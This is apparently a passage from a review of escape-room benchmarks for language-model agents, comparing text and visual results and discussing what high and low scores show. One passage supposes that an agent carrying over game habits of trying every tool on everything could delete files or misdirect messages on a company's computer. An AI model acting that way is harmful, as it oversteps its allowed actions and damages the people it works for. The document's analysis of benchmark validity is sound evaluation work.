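Training in several environments may reduce the problem. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that agents trained in several environments, one after another or mixed together, do better in new ones. *GlyphBench* (2026) applies the idea to a wide range of spatial text games and includes a separate set of reasoning problems to test for transfer. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a model was trained on escape rooms like those in EscapeBench and then tested on web or software tasks.

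### What text leaves out

A person in a real escape room has to notice the screws on a licence plate among hundreds of other details. In EscapeBench, the description mentions the screws, and the list of items includes the plate. Writers also rarely describe objects that don't matter, so a mention is a clue. The agent still has to think of using a screwdriver, but it doesn't have to pick out the screws for itself.

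Two escape-room tests from 2025 use images instead of text. *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 20 rooms in which the agent turns to face each wall and inspects objects more closely. An ideal run takes about 27 steps. People escaped 82.5% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model without added modules, escaped less than 7% of the time within 300 steps.

Seeing the rooms was only part of the difficulty. Lim and colleagues also had vision models describe the rooms in words, then gave the descriptions to the language models that the vision models are built on. The table shows how often each version escaped with memory modules, reasoning modules and hints.

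| Vision model | Acts on images | Language model acts on descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 66.7% | 35.0% |
| InternVL2-40B | 8.3% | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 15.0% | 38.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Three of the four models did better with descriptions than with images, although the descriptions contained only what the vision model had detected. The models must have detected enough to make more progress, but they reasoned less well about images than about words, a weakness that a text-only test would miss. InternVL2.5-38B was the exception, but a language model with extra training in reasoning reached an escape rate of 80.0% using InternVL2.5-38B's descriptions.

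Even VisEscape makes it easier to notice things than it would be in a real room, because the program lists the available actions at every step, including the names of objects to inspect. In the more realistic *EscapeCraft* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent walks around a three-dimensional room, turns and tilts its view, and has to aim at an object to pick it up. The paper argues that words can't capture some visual information, and that text gives an agent few chances to decide how far to walk or turn.

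In the easiest rooms, the agent only has to find the door and open it without a key, which would take a single click on a listed item in EscapeBench. People always escaped, in an average of 5.7 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet escaped from 73% of the rooms and took 22 steps. In the hardest rooms, which require a password and a key, people still escaped every time, GPT-4o escaped 71% of the time, and Claude 40%.

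In one extra room, the password was a pattern of numbers on the wall. GPT-4o recognized the pattern and escaped within five steps when it was beside the door. After Wang, Dong and colleagues moved the pattern away from the door, GPT-4o went back and forth between the bed and the wall without realizing that the pattern was the password. A text game would have to mention the numbers, which would give away much of the answer.

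Success can also be misleading, because models sometimes succeed by luck. One model picked up a key while aiming at a television. Wang, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the models' stated intentions matched what they picked up, on a scale from 0 (pure luck) to 100. The three models whose scores they list averaged between 22 and 27, which suggests that many successful grabs were lucky. The judge is itself a language model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

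Moving from text to images also changes which model looks best.

| Model | EscapeBench: hints needed | VisEscape: share of milestones reached | EscapeCraft: rooms escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 11% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 19% | 61% |

Claude needed the fewest hints in EscapeBench but reached the fewest milestones in VisEscape and escaped from the fewest rooms in EscapeCraft. The differences in EscapeBench are small, and Claude completed slightly more VisEscape rooms than the other two models. Still, these results don't support choosing an agent for a visual task by its score in a text game. They all come from older models, and current ones may have a smaller gap between their performance on text and on images.

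### From puzzle rooms to general capability

An agent could do well in both text and images and still not be generally capable. Lim and colleagues themselves warn that escape rooms may not represent real situations, which are more complex and contain less familiar objects. Raji and colleagues, quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), call it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present any test as general purpose.

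The main obstacle to treating a high score as evidence of general ability is content validity, because the games leave out many of the difficulties of real tasks. The agent usually has one fixed goal, and few other characters act on their own. An agent that handles a company's refunds has to deal with unclear requests, conflicting rules and customers who may be lying, and a perfect score in an escape room doesn't show whether it can.

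Some habits that work in a game would be dangerous elsewhere. In EscapeBench, an agent can safely try every tool on every item, but the same approach on a company's computer could delete files or send messages to the wrong people. A score that rewards persistence doesn't show whether an agent would be more careful on the company's computer.

An agent's success can also come partly from the environment. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) discusses this problem in simulated markets, where the simulation partly creates the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agents. Someone who saw only that an agent escaped in EscapeBench could make the same mistake, because the hints guarantee that every run ends in escape.

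### What does a low score show?

A low score can make an agent look weaker than it is, especially when a single obstacle can end a run. GPT-4o with memory and reasoning modules escaped from VisEscape rooms only 13% of the time. When Lim and colleagues gave it a hint after 30 steps without progress, it escaped 95% of the time and needed help with only about 21% of the milestones.

These figures are consistent with each other. A room has 8.4 milestones on average. If GPT-4o reaches each one unaided with a probability of 0.79, its chance of reaching all of them is 0.79^8.4, or about 14%. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model could hardly play, although it could reach about four-fifths of the milestones unaided.

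The step budget can have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues argued that for most models, more than 100 steps in Jericho would usually prolong a fruitless search rather than "reveal hidden competence". They named Claude Opus 4.6 as the main exception. GPT-6 Astra's score more than doubled with 500 steps, so the 100-step limit had hidden much of its competence. The budget doesn't explain most of the remaining gap, though.

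The 100-step scores were deliberately not adjusted for what is achievable in 100 steps, partly because adjusted scores would no longer be comparable across step limits. That is a sound reason, but readers who see a low score in a table need to know that even the walkthroughs fall far short of 100% within that limit.

Guo and colleagues answer the objection that their puzzles are simply strange by saying that people faced the same unfamiliar functions and still did better. But not every failure is a failure of reasoning, as GPT-5's missing inputs show. In other tests, the harness may not have let the agent see its own earlier thoughts, or the designers may have rejected a sensible solution, as probably happened often in CreativityBench.

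Before concluding from a low score that an agent lacks an ability, researchers can change one condition at a time by extending the budget, restoring the agent's memory, or offering a hint. They can also ask people whether the rejected actions should have worked. If the agent still fails at the same kind of step, it is much more likely that it lacks the ability.

### How long does a limit last?

Even a real weakness may not last. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful comparison because its players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

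In March, it was reasonable to conclude that the language models of the time were very bad at working out unfamiliar games, but concluding that language models can't learn to do this would have been proved wrong within eight months.

The score may have risen because the models became better at exploring in general, or because their developers trained them on similar games. If they were trained on similar games, they may score lower than 70.3% in a truly unfamiliar one. Under either explanation, the earlier score of under 1% did not reveal a lasting limit.

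Fast progress on one test does not guarantee fast progress on another, and GPT-6 Astra still did badly in *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker*. Researchers who want to argue that such a weakness is permanent would need to show that it persists across several model generations and in different harnesses, or explain what in the design of language models causes it. The EscapeBench results can't support that argument because they cover only models from 2024.
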